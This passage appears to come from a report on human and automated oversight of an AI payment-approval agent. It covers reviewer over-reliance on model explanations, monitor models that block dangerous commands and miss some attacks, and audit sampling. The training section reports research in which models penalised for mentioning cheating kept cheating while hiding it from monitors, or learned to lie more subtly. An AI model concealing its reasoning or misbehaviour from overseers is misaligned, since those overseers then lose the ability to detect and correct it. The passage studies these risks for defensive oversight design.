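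Choice blindness is an imperfect analogy too, because a person has a memory of the chosen face and fails to use it, whereas a model given an altered record may have no other trace of its decision. Even so, Devasier's fact-checking model often produced arguments against a verdict forced on it, perhaps because it still had the evidence. A company can also rerun its agent with one fact changed, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with their subjects, so it can learn more about the agent's reasons than about those of its staff.

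### Changing the review

A company can show reviewers the evidence before the model's reason. The experiment by Irons and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because people saw passages or an explanation, not one followed by the other. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let 208 people open the evidence behind an AI's fact-checks. People rated the evidence the most useful information, but used it less when they also had an explanation. That is a reason to hold the explanation back until the reviewer has looked at the file.

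Reading the whole article took only about 20 seconds longer than reading an explanation. For the 1,040 parked payments in the audit example, that would add about six hours a year, though a supplier's file would take longer to read. Selected passages are quicker, but people who saw them rejected 16% of the right answers, and a company whose reviewers did the same would delay payments to legitimate suppliers at that rate. The company could also make reviewers record a decision before seeing the agent's. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompts to deliberate reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less.

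Some evidence supports asking for the strongest opposing reason. When Palod and colleagues showed people arguments for and against an answer, they accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 58.0% when they saw only arguments in favour. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference. People also accepted fewer right answers, 67.7% instead of 74.0%. For payments, rejecting more wrong answers is probably worth rejecting some right ones too, provided the opposing reason includes a specific fact from the file.

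Another model can check the proposed action. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and its performance did not decline during a session. Deliberate attacks are harder to stop. In a test with Apollo Research, the check missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The check also uses extra computation and can block legitimate work. The checking model should have access to the agent's reasoning where possible, since Forkast reports that monitors with access only to GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were significantly less reliable.

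What happens after the check matters as much as its accuracy. In Yan's study, the model flagged every excessive action, and people then approved nearly half of them. Irons's participants had been told that the explanation came from a different AI checking the answer, which may have made them trust it more. The system should therefore hold the payment if a check fails until somebody supplies the missing fact, which is a stronger safeguard than a paragraph of reassurance or warning beside the approve button.

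Adding a second human reviewer would not make parking worthwhile. Two people who each catch 13.6% of fraudulent payments would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent. But the review would then cost 160 euros, so they would have to catch 42% to justify it. Their mistakes probably would not be independent if both relied on the same sentence.

#### Checking payments that nobody parked

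Reviewers who see only parked cases never learn which approvals were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser over five conversations. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% when they did not. A finance team could get similar feedback by following up on approved payments, though it would arrive much later.

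Suppose the agent approves 8,960 payments a year and 0.5% of them are wrong. A random sample of 300 has a 78% chance of containing at least one wrong approval, because 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78. Checking the sample costs 24,000 euros at 80 euros per payment. The company can spend less by sampling large payments more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

The company can also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert fictitious fraudulent payments that cannot go out. It can then measure how many the reviewers catch and tell them at once when they miss one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, and rotating people between tasks.

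All of this adds to the reviewers' work, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond some point, sending more cases to a person makes a system less safe. Its example is a reviewer who has approved hundreds of routine actions and then approves a malicious one without checking it properly. A company that starts sampling approved payments for review should therefore also look for parked payments that code can settle without a reviewer, such as those whose phone confirmation has since arrived.

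#### Leaving the justification out of training

A company that trains its own agent can reward correct decisions and leave the justification ungraded. The main evidence for leaving it ungraded comes from research on reasoning traces. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. Gulf News' *AI that lies?* describes the same danger in a later OpenAI study, where punishing dishonesty risked teaching models to lie more subtly. Rewarding justifications that finance managers like could have a similar effect, though neither study tested this.

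Justifications that are left ungraded in training may stay vague or badly written. The company can partly fix this through the prompt and the schema, for example by requiring a pointer to a specific entry in the file. Leaving the text ungraded also does not guarantee that it is faithful, because the model can still imitate justifications from its training data, and training on the decisions can change the text as a side effect. A company that buys access to a finished model has no control over how the provider trained it.

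Some training on explanations makes them more accurate. Plunkett's models became better at reporting the weights behind their choices because the researchers knew the true weights and could reward accurate reports. A company could train a payment agent in a similar way. It could run each case repeatedly to find those in which the bank's country changes the decision, then reward the agent for mentioning the country in those cases. This requires many runs per case, and the agent may learn to report only the influences the company has tested.
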